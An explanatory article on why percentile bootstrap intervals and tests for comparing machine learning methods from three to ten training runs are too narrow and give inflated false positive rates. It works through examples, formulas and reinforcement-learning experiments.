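# Bootstrap confidence intervals and tests for comparing machine learning methods from a few runs

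## What does a bootstrap comparison of two methods do?

Machine learning researchers usually compare two training methods by training each one several times, scoring every trained model on the same benchmark, and comparing the average scores. A run is one complete training and evaluation, which yields one score. Scores vary between runs of the same method, so a gap between two averages can come from chance. The bootstrap estimates how much the gap varies by chance. It draws new samples, with replacement, from the observed scores, recomputes the gap on each new sample, and uses the spread of those gaps to build a confidence interval. Many papers count a difference as real if the interval excludes zero, often with only three to ten runs per method. The procedure assumes that the observed scores resemble the full range of scores the method could produce, and three to ten scores may not.

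### Why scores vary, and why papers report so few

Training a neural network involves chance at many points. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), a textbook on agents that learn from rewards by trial and error, lists random initial weights, the sampling of training data, the agent's exploration, randomness in the environment, graphics processors that do not repeat their arithmetic exactly, and the choice of evaluation scenarios. Most of these depend on the seed, the number that starts a program's random number generator, so researchers tend to say "five seeds" when they mean five runs.

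Results can vary widely between training runs that differ only in their seed. *RE-0* (2026), a study of robot-control agents, trained a model three times with the same data and recipe but different seeds. On a restacking task, the three models succeeded in 31, 44 and 36 of 50 attempts. On a task involving a spill, they succeeded in 50, 33 and 33, compared with 34 for the model before this training, so only one seed showed an improvement. Some of this variation comes from the evaluation itself. A model with a true success rate of 74%, the average on the restacking task, would have a standard deviation of about three successes across repeated evaluations of 50 attempts. The restacking counts have a standard deviation of 6.6, about twice that, so evaluation noise alone probably doesn't explain them, although three values give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation.

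Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, gave the best-known demonstration that random seeds alone can produce an apparent difference between methods. They ran one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the seed, then split the runs into two sets of five and averaged each set. The two averaged learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms.

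More runs would help, but each one requires a full training. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, noted that every deep reinforcement learning paper in Henderson and colleagues' review, their own included, used five seeds or fewer. Faster training allows more seeds. The simulator in the benchmark *CRAX* (2026) is fast enough for 20 seeds in each of eight environments, or 160 trainings per method. Few projects with large models have the budget for that many.

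### Testing for a difference

Each method has a true mean score, which is its average over all possible runs. A comparison uses the observed averages to estimate the difference between the two true means. The null hypothesis is that this true difference is zero.

A false positive, or type I error, occurs when a test detects a difference even though the null hypothesis is true. The false positive rate is how often this happens when the two methods are equal, and it is conventionally set at 5%. Power is the probability of detecting a real difference of a given size, and it grows with the size of the difference and the number of runs. A test with low power will often miss a real difference, so a result of "no significant difference" from such a test is poor evidence that two methods perform equally well.

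A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a procedure that should, over many repetitions of the whole experiment, contain the true value 95% of the time. The percentage of intervals that actually contain the true value is called the procedure's coverage. Any single interval either contains the true value or does not, so coverage describes only the procedure.

The coverage of a bootstrap interval determines the false positive rate of the test based on it. Suppose the two methods are equal, so that the true difference is zero. The interval then misses the true value exactly when it excludes zero. If a 95% interval covers the true value 95% of the time, calling the difference significant when the interval excludes zero gives a 5% false positive rate. If its actual coverage is only 90%, the false positive rate is 10%. In *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026), bootstrap intervals with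 a nominal level of 95% covered the true value in simulated data 90.0% of the time with 50 seeds and 93.3% with 200. Those intervals were for a more complicated quantity than a difference in means, so the figures do not carry over directly, but they show that actual coverage can fall short of the nominal level.

### The percentile bootstrap, step by step

Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, introduced the bootstrap as a more widely applicable relative of the jackknife, an older method that recomputes an estimate with one observation left out at a time. Repeating an experiment thousands of times would show how much its average varies, but this is impractical. Efron instead proposed putting probability 1/n on each of the n observed values and sampling from that distribution in place of the unknown population. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, calls this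 the plug-in principle, which means substituting an estimate for something unknown, in this case an entire distribution.

For two independent groups of n runs each, the procedure goes as follows.

1. Draw n scores at random, with replacement, from method A's n observed scores. Some scores will usually appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Do the same, separately, with method B's scores.
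3. Subtract the mean of the second resample from the mean of the first and record the difference.
4. Repeat these steps *B* times, often 10,000. (The letter is conventional and has nothing to do with method B.)
5. Sort the recorded differences. The range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile is the 95% percentile interval, and the standard deviation of the differences is the bootstrap standard error, an estimate of how much the observed difference would vary if one repeated the experiment.

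The bootstrap test, in the sense that matters for most machine learning papers, rejects the null hypothesis when this interval excludes zero.

Take five runs per method. Method A scores 71, 74, 69, 77 and 74, with a mean of 73.0. Method B scores 70, 69, 73, 66 and 69, with a mean of 69.4. The observed difference is 3.6 points. Three possible resamples look like this:

| Drawn from A | Mean | Drawn from B | Mean | Difference |
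|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74, 69, 74, 71, 74 | 72.4 | 69, 73, 70, 69, 73 | 70.8 | 1.6 |
| 77, 77, 74, 71, 74 | 74.6 | 66, 69, 69, 70, 66 | 68.0 | 6.6 |
| 69, 71, 69, 74, 71 | 70.8 | 73, 70, 73, 69, 70 | 71.0 | −0.2 |

Over many resamples, the differences center around 3.6 with a standard error of about 1.59, and the percentile interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 6.7. Just over 1% of resamples give a difference of zero or less, like the one in the last row. Because the interval excludes zero, the bootstrap test rejects the null hypothesis, and a paper would report that method A is significantly better. The calculation cannot establish whether ten training runs are enough to justify that conclusion.

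The interval has to be for the difference between the two means. Separate percentile intervals run from about 70.6 to 75.4 for method A and from about 67.4 to 71.4 for method B. These intervals overlap, so a reader who took overlap to mean "no significant difference" would reach the opposite conclusion from the same ten numbers. Requiring that the intervals not overlap is a stricter test, with a false positive rate well below 5% when the separate intervals are accurate.

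### Paired runs

Sometimes run i of one method is paired with run i of the other because both used the same data split or the same starting conditions. The analyst then computes the n differences within pairs, resamples them with replacement, and takes the mean of each resample. The percentiles of these means give the confidence interval, as before. In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a tutorial for student researchers, Krishnamachari (2026) insists on bootstrapping the differences for paired data, not the two groups separately. Pairing helps when the two runs in a pair tend to do well or badly together, because subtracting one result from the other cancels the variation they share.

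*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) follows this design with 50 seeds. Runs with the same index start with identical random number generators for every variant, each comparison averages 50 differences, and the intervals come from 50,000 resamples. How much a shared seed helps depends on the methods, because two algorithms that use random numbers differently may share little beyond their first few steps.

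The pairs must come from the design of the experiment. The ten scores above have no partners, so any pairing of them is arbitrary. Pairing them in the order listed gives differences of 1, 5, −4, 11 and 5, a bootstrap standard error of 2.22, and an interval that includes zero. Sorting both lists first and pairing lowest with lowest gives differences of 3, 2, 5, 4 and 4, and a standard error of 0.46. The mean difference is 3.6 either way, but an analyst free to choose the pairs could make the evidence for it look much stronger or weaker.

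### More resamples are not more runs

The number of resamples, *B*, is a computing choice, while the number of runs, *n*, is the amount of evidence.

Raising *B* removes only the noise that the random resampling itself adds. When Efron tested variants of the method on samples of 13 values in 1979, he used 50 resamples per trial for some of them, because computing was expensive. Hesterberg now recommends 10,000 for routine use. His reasoning starts from the tail of the distribution, where the interval's ends lie. To have a 95% chance that a true tail probability of 2.5% comes out between 2.25% and 2.75%, one needs

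1.96 × √(0.025 × 0.975 / *B*) ≤ 0.0025,

which gives *B* of about 15,000. For means of a few scores that takes a moment on a laptop, and a borderline result is a good reason to take more. Two people with the same data should not reach different conclusions because their random draws differed.

With five runs per method, random draws are unnecessary. Each group allows 5⁵ = 3,125 ordered resamples, so the two groups together allow about 9.8 million combinations, and a computer can go through them all. This gives the exact bootstrap distribution, the same one that an infinite *B* would give. Its centre is still 3.6 and its interval still runs from roughly 0.5 to 6.7. If method A's five runs happened to be lucky, every resample is still drawn from those runs. Hesterberg points out that the bootstrap distribution centres on the observed statistic and not on the true value, so it can describe the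 precision of an estimate but cannot improve the estimate.

*How Much, Then Where* (2026), a study of training methods for agents that act over many turns, compares two methods using 10,000 resamples of only three seeds, and also resamples the test items within each seed. Drawing three seeds with replacement gives only ten distinct combinations, so the 10,000 resamples reuse the same ten sets of trained models, and about one in nine contains the same seed three times. All three of the paper's intervals exclude zero, but it describes their coverage as approximate and gives more weight to the difference having the same sign in all nine pairings of seed and environment.

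Adding runs usually narrows the interval. The standard error of a mean shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many runs halve it. *CRAX* measured this on real training runs. The half-width of the 95% interval, relative to the mean score, fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five, and fell more slowly after that. In two of the eight environments, however, the interval was narrower at three seeds than at 20, because the first runs happened to agree. A narrow interval from three runs can therefore mean that the method is stable, or that its instability has not shown up yet.

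If five trained models each play 100 evaluation episodes, they produce 500 scores, but n is still five. Krishnamachari calls the mistake of treating all 500 as separate runs pseudoreplication. He recommends reducing each run to one number and resampling those numbers.

### From statistics to machine learning practice

Efron and Tibshirani's *An Introduction to the Bootstrap* (1993) has a chapter on the percentile interval and sections on two-sample problems and on how intervals relate to hypothesis tests. It became the standard reference, and machine learning papers still cite it. Henderson and colleagues cited it in 2018 when they proposed the bootstrap for deep reinforcement learning, pointing to its popularity in A/B testing, the comparison of two versions of a product on live users. They computed 95% bounds on each algorithm's mean score using 10,000 resamples, mostly from five runs per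 algorithm. They used the pivotal method, a variant that reflects the two percentiles around the observed estimate. The two versions almost coincide in nearly symmetric cases such as the worked example. Colas and colleagues then gave a four-step recipe for comparing two algorithms with the percentile version, including the rule about whether the interval excludes zero.

This procedure is still taught for samples of this size. Bista's textbook recommends bootstrap intervals as often more robust than the usual formula when scores are skewed or have heavy tails. Its code listing takes 10,000 resamples of five scores (0.86, 0.89, 0.83, 0.91 and 0.87) from one method, without comparing it to another, and the interval for the mean comes out at about 0.85 to 0.90. Krishnamachari's tutorial, from the same year, also makes the bootstrap its default but warns that percentile intervals become optimistic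 below about eight runs. Hesterberg's worked example has ten observations per group, twice as many as Bista's, and he still cautions that percentile intervals are too short in samples that small.

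## Why is the interval too narrow when there are few runs?

If two methods are identical and each has five runs, the bootstrap test should find a difference 5% of the time. For normally distributed scores, it finds one closer to 12% of the time because the percentile interval is too short. Hesterberg attributes this to three causes. First, resampled scores vary less than fresh runs would. Second, the interval doesn't account for the possibility that a few runs give a poor estimate of the spread. Third, a small set of scores is usually skewed by chance, which moves the ends of the interval at random.

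### Resampled scores vary too little

The n observed scores, which serve as the bootstrap's stand-in population, have a variance of their own, the average squared distance from their mean:

σ̂² = (1/n) × Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

The usual sample variance, s², divides the same sum by n − 1 instead of n. Squared distances add up to less around the sample's own mean than around any other point, including the true mean, so dividing by n gives, on average, only (n − 1)/n of the true variance. Dividing by n − 1 corrects for this, but the bootstrap makes no such correction.

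The mean of n draws from the stand-in population has a standard error of σ̂/√n, while the usual formula gives s/√n. The bootstrap standard error is therefore too small, at √((n − 1)/n) times the usual one. Hesterberg calls this narrowness bias. The ratio is 0.71 for two runs, 0.82 for three, 0.89 for five, 0.95 for ten and 0.97 for twenty.

In the earlier example with five scores each from methods A and B, method A's squared distances from its mean of 73 add up to 38. Its bootstrap variance is therefore 38/5 = 7.6, while s² is 38/4 = 9.5. For method B, the bootstrap variance is 5.04 and s² is 6.3. The standard error of the difference in means is √((7.6 + 5.04)/5) = 1.59 by the bootstrap and √((9.5 + 6.3)/5) = 1.78 by the usual formula.

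The n in this factor is the size of each group that the bootstrap resamples separately, regardless of the number of groups. Hesterberg met an extreme case at the U.K. Department of Work and Pensions, which wanted to bootstrap a survey of welfare cheating. The survey sampled two people from each stratum, or subgroup, so the bootstrap standard error would have been 29% too small even with hundreds of strata. A benchmark with many tasks and a few runs on each has the same structure.

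### A poor estimate of the spread

In a normal distribution, 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, so for roughly symmetric data the percentile interval is close to x̄ ± 1.96 σ̂/√n. The multiplier 1.96 would be right if the standard error were known, but the standard error is estimated from the same few scores as the mean and can be far from the true value. For five normal scores, the sample standard deviation s falls below the true standard deviation 59% of the time and below half of it 9% of the time. For three scores, the figures are 63% and 22%.

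Underestimating the standard error lowers the interval's coverage more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it. If the estimate is 20% too large, coverage rises 3.1 points to 98.1%, but if it is 20% too small, coverage falls 6.7 points to 88.3%. So even when the estimate is right on average, average coverage is below 95%.

Student's t distribution allows for this. It describes how the difference between a sample mean and the true mean, divided by its estimated standard error, varies when the scores are normally distributed. Its tails are heavier than the normal curve's by an amount that depends on the degrees of freedom, the amount of independent information behind the estimate of the spread. A single group of n scores has n − 1 degrees of freedom, and two groups of n with the same true spread have 2(n − 1) together. The multiplier that replaces 1.96 is 2.31 for two groups of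 five, 2.78 for five paired differences, and 4.30 for three paired differences.

The two corrections change the verdict on methods A and B:

| Interval for the difference | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap, approximately | 3.6 ± 1.96 × 1.59 | 0.5 to 6.7 |
| With n − 1 in the variance | 3.6 ± 1.96 × 1.78 | 0.1 to 7.1 |
| With n − 1 and the t multiplier | 3.6 ± 2.31 × 1.78 | −0.5 to 7.7 |

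The last row is the standard t interval, which includes zero. The same t calculation gives a p-value of about 0.08, which is the probability of a difference at least this large between two equal methods. The difference was significant under the bootstrap test.

The gap is wider for paired runs, because they have half as many degrees of freedom. For five paired differences, Hesterberg gives a factor of 0.894 for the standard error and 0.706 for the multiplier, so the percentile interval is about 63% as long as the t interval. *On the Assessment of Bootstrap Intervals for Samples of Fixed Size* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2024) compares average lengths of 95% intervals for five normal values with a standard deviation of 1. The t interval averaged 2.33 and the percentile interval 1.45. An interval built from the true standard deviation, which is unknown in practice, was 1.75 long. Wang and colleagues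 call it illogical that the percentile interval, which has to estimate the standard deviation, is shorter than the interval that uses its true value.

### Accidental skewness

The percentile interval follows the shape of the sample, so if a few scores are much higher than the rest, it extends further to the right. When the population is skewed in that direction, this helps a little, although Hesterberg calculates that in large samples the interval has only about a third of the asymmetry it should have. When the population is symmetric, the sample's skewness is noise, but the interval still follows it.

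This is clearest with three runs. A resample of three scores has a 1/27, or 3.7%, chance of being three copies of the lowest score, and the same chance of being three copies of the highest. That is more than the 2.5% that the interval cuts off at each end, so the interval always runs from the lowest score to the highest. If the scores are 70, 71 and 75, the mean is 72 and the interval reaches 2 points below it and 3 above. If the middle score is 74 instead, the interval is the same, but the mean is 73, so the interval reaches 3 points below it and 2 above.

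Random movement of the ends lowers coverage, as random width does, because an end loses more coverage by moving inward than it gains by moving outward. But the effect is small. Wang and colleagues compared the percentile bootstrap with a parametric version, which draws its resamples from a normal curve with the sample's mean and variance σ̂². Those resamples are too narrow in the same way but have no accidental skewness. With five normal values and 5,000 resamples, the 95% percentile interval covered the true mean 83.8% of the time and the parametric one 84.5%, so accidental skewness accounted for about 0.7 points of the 11-point shortfall. With 31 values, both intervals covered it 93.6% of the time.

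If two identical methods have the same number of runs, the difference between their mean scores has a symmetric distribution even when the scores are skewed, because the two groups' skewness cancels. Any asymmetry in the interval is then due to chance variation in the sampled scores.

### An approximate false positive rate

For normal data, the variance factor and the missing t multiplier combine into one formula. Suppose that two methods have the same true mean and the same true spread, with n runs each. Call the observed difference d and its usual standard error SE. The bootstrap standard error is √((n − 1)/n) × SE, so the bootstrap test rejects the null hypothesis when

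|d| > 1.96 × √((n − 1)/n) × SE.

Dividing both sides by SE leaves d/SE on the left, which follows the t distribution with 2(n − 1) degrees of freedom. Writing T for a variable with that distribution,

false positive rate ≈ P(|T| > 1.96 × √((n − 1)/n)).

For paired runs the formula is the same, but T has n − 1 degrees of freedom. With n = 5 the threshold is 1.75, and |T| exceeds it 15.4% of the time for paired runs (4 degrees of freedom), compared with 11.8% for unpaired runs (8 degrees of freedom).

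| Runs per method, n | Threshold | Two separate groups | Paired runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.39 | 30% | 40% |
| 3 | 1.60 | 18% | 25% |
| 4 | 1.70 | 14% | 19% |
| 5 | 1.75 | 12% | 15% |
| 6 | 1.79 | 10% | 13% |
| 8 | 1.83 | 9% | 11% |
| 10 | 1.86 | 8% | 10% |
| 20 | 1.91 | 6% | 7% |
| 50 | 1.94 | 6% | 6% |

*Approximate false positive rates of the bootstrap test at a nominal 5%, for normal scores.*

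These figures are approximate because the formula treats the bootstrap distribution as a normal curve, which ignores accidental skewness and the small number of values that a resample mean can take. For paired runs, Hesterberg gives the error on each side of the interval as 7.7% for five values, 4.8% for ten and 3.6% for twenty, and doubling those gives the table's last column. Simulations by Wang and colleagues put the total at 16.2% for five values, slightly above the formula's 15.4%, as expected when skewness is left out. Benchmark scores are often far from normal, so real rates can differ from the table in either direction.

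With two groups of five runs, dividing by n instead of n − 1 would raise the false positive rate from 5% to 7.3% if the multiplier were right. Using 1.96 as the multiplier would raise it to 8.6% if the variance were right. For five paired runs the rates are 6.8% and 12.2%, so the wrong multiplier has the larger effect there. Correcting only the variance, which is easier, still leaves too many false positives.

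Above about five runs, doubling the number of runs roughly halves the excess over 5%. For two groups, the excess falls from 6.8 percentage points at n = 5 to 2.9 at n = 10 and 1.4 at n = 20.

Despite the higher rates for paired runs, a paired analysis can still have more power than an unpaired one when the runs in a pair share much of their variation, but it needs a bigger correction for the same number of runs.

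### A floor that does not depend on normality

For paired runs, there is a simple argument that the bootstrap cannot do well with fewer than six pairs, whatever the distribution, so dropping the normal assumption would not solve the problem.

The mean of a resample always lies between the smallest and largest observed values. The ends of a percentile interval are resample means, so the interval stays within the range of the data. If all the paired differences have the same sign, every resample mean has that sign too, and the interval excludes zero.

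Suppose the two methods are identical and no pair is tied. Each difference is then equally likely to be positive or negative, so the probability that all n have the same sign is

2 × (1/2)ⁿ = 2^(1−n).

That is 25% for three pairs, 12.5% for four, 6.25% for five and 3.1% for six. Unless there are exact ties, the false positive rate cannot be lower than this, so no percentile interval for a mean can hold a 5% rate with five pairs or fewer. The same limit applies when two methods have equal means but a difference is positive with some probability p other than 1/2, because pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ is smallest at p = 1/2.

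Wang and colleagues proved that the coverage of a percentile interval for the mean of n normally distributed values cannot exceed 1 − 2^(1−n), and showed that the same limit applies to the median of any symmetric continuous distribution. With five values the limit is 93.75%, so no percentile interval can have true 95% coverage. Asking for a 99% interval does not help, because a percentile interval cannot extend beyond the smallest and largest observed values.

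With three paired differences, every bootstrap interval at a confidence level of 93% or higher is the full range of the differences. The test therefore rejects the null hypothesis exactly when all three differences have the same sign, which happens 25% of the time when the methods are identical. Raising the confidence level further doesn't lower this rate. Even with 10,000 resamples, the test only shows whether one method won all three times.

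A similar floor applies to two separate groups. If every score from one method is higher than every score from the other, all resampled differences have the same sign. When the methods are identical and no scores are tied, every way of dividing the 2n ranked scores between the two groups is equally likely, and two of those ways separate the groups completely. The probability of complete separation is therefore 2 divided by the number of ways to choose n scores out of 2n.

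| n | Distinct resamples of one group | Floor, paired runs | Floor, two separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | 10 | 25% | 10% |
| 4 | 35 | 12.5% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 126 | 6.25% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 462 | 3.1% | 0.2% |

With two runs per method, the 33% is the exact false positive rate, because the most extreme resampled difference has a probability of 1/16, which again exceeds 2.5%. The normal approximation gave 30%. From four runs per method, the minimum false positive rate set by non-overlapping groups drops below 5%, so it no longer rules out an accurate interval. The percentile interval is still much too narrow, because it rarely reaches the edge of the possible range. With five scores, a resample that repeats the lowest one five times occurs on average only once in 3,125 draws.

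### What theorems about large samples say at n = 5

Textbooks often justify the bootstrap with theorems about what happens as n grows. A 95% interval should miss the true value on each side 2.5% of the time. An interval is called first-order accurate if the difference between its actual and nominal miss rates on each side shrinks like 1/√n, and second-order accurate if the difference shrinks like 1/n. The percentile interval and the ordinary t interval are first-order accurate. The bootstrap-t interval, which resamples the estimate divided by its standard error, is second-order accurate.

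The 1/√n error comes from skewness, which makes an interval miss too often on one side and too seldom on the other. These errors cancel when the two sides are added together, so *Studentized Cheap Bootstrap* (2026) describes two-sided errors of order 1/n as relatively easy to achieve and aims for 1/n². Hall's *On the Bootstrap and Confidence Intervals* explains why resampling a standardized estimate reduces the error on each side. The normal curve is the first term of a series, called an Edgeworth expansion, whose later terms correct for the shape of the data. Resampling implicitly estimates the first of those corrections. With five runs, it has to do so from the skewness of five scores.

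Hall (1988), in *Theoretical Comparison of Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, used such expansions to compare seven bootstrap methods. Owen (2025), in *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*, reprints the resulting formulas. For the percentile interval at 95%, the coverage error is approximately

(0.117/n) × (−3.35 − 0.72κ − 0.37γ²),

where γ is the skewness of the population and κ its kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are compared with a normal curve. (The factor 0.117 is twice the height of the normal curve at 1.96. The reprint omits the 2, which Owen (2025), in *Coverage errors for Student's t confidence intervals comparable to those in Hall*, includes.) The constant −3.35 is the large-sample form of the variance factor and the missing t multiplier. It vanishes for the t interval. By Owen's derivation, about 70% of it comes from the multiplier and the rest from dividing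 by n.

For normal data κ and γ are zero, and the formula gives an error of −0.39/n. It is easy to check how well this works with few runs:

| n | False positive rate from the large-sample formula | From the t distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| 10 | 8.9% | 9.6% |
| 5 | 12.8% | 15.4% |
| 3 | 18.1% | 25.1% |

*One group or paired runs, normal scores.*

At n = 20 the theory is nearly exact. At n = 5 it misses a quarter of the excess error, and at n = 3 more than a third, because the terms it omits, which shrink like 1/n², are still large. Normal data are also the easy case for the theory. Owen reports that the formulas predicted a coverage below zero for the lognormal distribution, which has a very long right tail.

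A higher order of accuracy does not guarantee a better interval at these sizes either. The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval shifts the percentiles of the percentile interval to allow for bias and skewness, and it is second-order accurate. In Owen's simulations with ten draws from the exponential distribution, which is moderately skewed, BCa intervals covered the true mean 87.7% of the time and first-order t intervals 90.0%. The order describes how fast the error shrinks as the sample grows, not how large the error is in a small sample. Owen simulated samples of 2 to 20 and found that below about ten observations the results often differed greatly from the large-sample pattern. He notes that the choice of method matters most in small samples, where theory helps least.

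### Does the bootstrap make no assumptions?

For exponential data, Hesterberg finds the t interval more accurate than the percentile bootstrap interval up to n = 34, even though such data violate the t interval's assumptions. David Diez of OpenIntro, which publishes free statistics textbooks, compared the two intervals in a spreadsheet and found the t interval better up to a sample size of about 30. Many researchers instead choose the bootstrap for small samples, because it does not require normal data, and keep t intervals for large ones. Hesterberg calls this backward, and Diez would bet that a large majority of statisticians believe the bootstrap is better for small samples.

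The bootstrap doesn't assume that scores are normally distributed, but it does make other assumptions, including that the runs are independent. *When the bootstrap doesn't work* (2017), a blog post by a statistician, puts correlation first among the reasons for failure. If five runs all start from the same pretrained model, resampling them can't show how much the score would change with a different one. The post also counts the bootstrap as working if its variance or its intervals are right in large samples, so a method can meet that standard and still do poorly with five runs.

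The bootstrap assumes that the observed scores resemble the full range a method can produce, and this assumption is also easy to violate with few runs. If one training run in ten collapses to a very low score, five runs will contain no collapse 59% of the time. The bootstrap interval then doesn't account for collapses. The t interval doesn't either, because it uses the same five scores, but it is wider, which gives some protection.

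A useful confidence interval for the mean requires some assumption about the distribution of scores. Owen cites a 1956 theorem by Bahadur and Savage about procedures that guarantee 95% coverage of the mean for essentially every distribution that has one. The intervals from any such procedure must also contain any other given value at least 95% of the time. This is because a very rare, very extreme score can move the mean as far as one likes without appearing in the sample.

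This obstacle disappears when the scores have known limits. If every score lies between 0 and 100%, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray, gives an interval with guaranteed coverage, but for five runs that interval is the observed mean plus or minus 61 points. Hesterberg suggests that for the very smallest samples it may be better to add an assumption, such as a particular family of distributions, than to rely on resampling.

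## How often does it find a difference between identical methods?

The approximate formula for the false positive rate assumes normally distributed scores, and real training scores often aren't normal. Comparing a method with itself measures the rate directly. Both groups of runs come from the same code, so every difference the test finds is a false positive. When reinforcement learning researchers did this with real training runs, the bootstrap test found a difference about 10% of the time with five runs per group.

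### Forty-two runs of one algorithm

In their 2018 tutorial, Colas and colleagues compared two sets of five training runs of the same program, a standard implementation of the 2015 algorithm DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient). They trained it on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, and scored each run by its average reward over the last 100 evaluation episodes. The 95% bootstrap interval for the difference between the two sets ran from 259 to 1,564. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, gave a p-value of 0.031. Both tests therefore wrongly found a significant difference.

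A test with a true false positive rate of 5% makes this mistake once in twenty comparisons, so one case says little about the bootstrap. To measure the rate, Colas and colleagues took 42 runs of DDPG on the same task. For each n from 2 to 21, they repeated these steps about 1,000 times:

1. Draw two groups of n runs at random from the 42, with no run in both groups.
2. Treat the groups as results from two different algorithms and test for a difference.
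3. Record whether the test rejects the null hypothesis.

With five runs per group, the bootstrap test found a difference about 10% of the time and Welch's test slightly more than 5%. Colas and colleagues suggest that Welch's test exceeded 5% because the scores weren't normally distributed, as a histogram of the scores seemed to have two peaks. The bootstrap's rate rose with fewer runs, reaching an unavoidable one in three with two runs per group.

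The measured rate is slightly below the 12% that the approximate formula gives for two groups of five. Chance could explain the gap, because the 1,000 splits aren't independent experiments. The 42 runs are only enough for four pairs of five-run groups that share no runs.

The procedure estimates the rate correctly on average, since any ten runs drawn at random from the pool are ten independent runs of the algorithm. But a different pool of 42 runs could have given a noticeably different rate, and more splits would not reduce that uncertainty. So the experiment supports "about twice the stated 5%" better than it supports any exact figure.

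### A case where the two tests disagreed

Colas and colleagues also compared two different versions of DDPG. One explores by adding noise to the robot's actions, the other to the network's parameters. With five runs each, the mean scores were 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The bootstrap test rejected the null hypothesis, but Welch's test did not (p = 0.1).

The observed difference of 1,382 is 1.85 times its usual standard error of 745. With five runs per method, the bootstrap rejects at about 1.75 standard errors, whereas Welch's test needs about 2.3 here. A difference between those thresholds, like this one, is significant only by the bootstrap. The paper gives the bootstrap interval as 795 to 2,692, but the lower end is probably a misprint. The reported means and standard deviations imply about 75, so the interval would only just exclude zero.

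With ten runs per version, both tests found a difference, and the bootstrap interval ran from 732 to 2,612, so the bootstrap had been right with five runs. This is weak evidence in its favor, because a test that rejects too easily will be right more often whenever the difference is real. Welch's test had lacked power. Colas and colleagues calculated that, with five runs per version, it had a 51% chance of missing a difference of this size.

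### Simulated scores and 384 real runs

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) extended the experiment in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They simulated scores from a normal distribution, a mixture of two normal distributions with two peaks, and a lognormal distribution with a long right tail. They also trained two newer algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and twin delayed DDPG (TD3), 192 times each on Half-Cheetah. Colas published the code and all 384 learning curves in *rl_stats*.

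For each pair of distributions, they shifted the scores so that both methods had the same mean, drew n scores from each, ran the tests, and repeated this at least 1,000 times. In some simulations, one method's standard deviation was twice the other's. Real methods usually differ in more than their means, and unlike splitting one algorithm's runs, this design can include those other differences while keeping the means equal.

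The bootstrap test's false positive rate was very high in small samples and came close to 5% only above about 40 runs per method. This held for normal, two-peaked and lognormal scores. The recommended minimum for using the test therefore rose from 20 runs in the first paper to 50 in the second.

The approximate formula gives a false positive rate of 12% at five runs, 6.4% at 20 and 5.7% at 40, so the predicted error at 40 runs is small despite the stricter warning. With 1,000 repetitions, the measured rate has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points when the true rate is 5%. The predicted excess over 5% at 40 runs is also about 0.7 points, so that is roughly where the simulation can no longer distinguish the bootstrap from an accurate test. The 2018 experiment stopped at 21 runs per group, so it could not have shown how many runs it takes for the error to disappear.

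The paper shows false positive rates only as curves, but its supplement lists how often each test detected a real difference, so the formula can be checked against those numbers. For normally distributed scores and a true difference of half a standard deviation, the formula predicts that the bootstrap test finds a difference about 21% of the time with five runs, 25% with ten and 38% with 20. The simulated rates were 20.6%, 25.6% and 37.8%.

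The bootstrap had no advantage over Welch's test on real scores. With five runs per method and the same relative difference, it rejected 28.7% of the time on scores drawn from the SAC and TD3 runs, compared with 16.2% for Welch's test. The gap of about 12 percentage points was almost the same as for normal scores, where the rates were 20.6% and 8.9%.

Unequal spread alone had little effect on the false positive rates when one normal distribution had twice the standard deviation of the other. In theory, the rate for five runs per method rises only from about 12% to 13%.

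Skewness was a bigger problem when the two methods weren't equally skewed. With two lognormal distributions, one twice as spread out as the other, the bootstrap, the t-tests and the permutation test still had false positive rates of about 7% with more than 50 runs. For a normal distribution against a lognormal one with twice the spread, the rate was about 10% even in large samples. A small sample from a distribution with a long right tail usually contains few of its rare high scores, so its mean and spread both tend to be too low. These errors cancel in the difference if the two methods have the same skewness, but otherwise the interval tends to miss on one side, and a t multiplier doesn't correct that. An experiment that only splits one algorithm's runs can't detect this problem, because both groups have the same distribution.

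The simulation can't include failures that never happened in the pool it draws from. Even with 192 runs in the pool, a collapse that affects one run in 500 would be missing 68% of the time.

The real runs in both papers also come from one simulated robot and three related algorithms, the newest from 2018. The formula and the simulations give good reason to expect similar errors elsewhere, because the narrowness bias and the missing t multiplier don't depend on what the scores measure. But the exact error rate depends on the shape of the score distribution, which can change with the task and the method.

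### More recent evidence

Researchers still use the test with few runs. *RUBRIC* (2026), a paper on classification with unbalanced classes, marks a result with an arrow when the percentile interval for the mean difference over five or ten seeds excludes zero. It notes that five values allow only 126 distinct resamples, so coverage can differ from 95%, but doesn't estimate by how much. At the rate of about 15% for five paired runs, a table of 20 comparisons between equally good methods would contain about three arrows on average, instead of the one expected at a 5% rate.

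*Sequential Bootstrap for Out-of-Bag Error Estimation* (2025) shows that three runs can be misleading. It compares two ways of resampling a dataset for bagging, which trains many models on different resamples and combines their predictions. The study ran the comparison with 100 seeds and checked what seeds 1, 25 and 50 would have shown on their own. The three differences often had different signs, and even when their signs agreed, they did not always match the sign of the average over 100 seeds.

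That second outcome matters for the bootstrap test, because with three pairs it rejects whenever all three differences have the same sign. Each such reversal would have been a significant result in the wrong direction. But the study presents selected cases as an illustration, so it gives no false positive rate to compare with the 25% expected in theory for three pairs.

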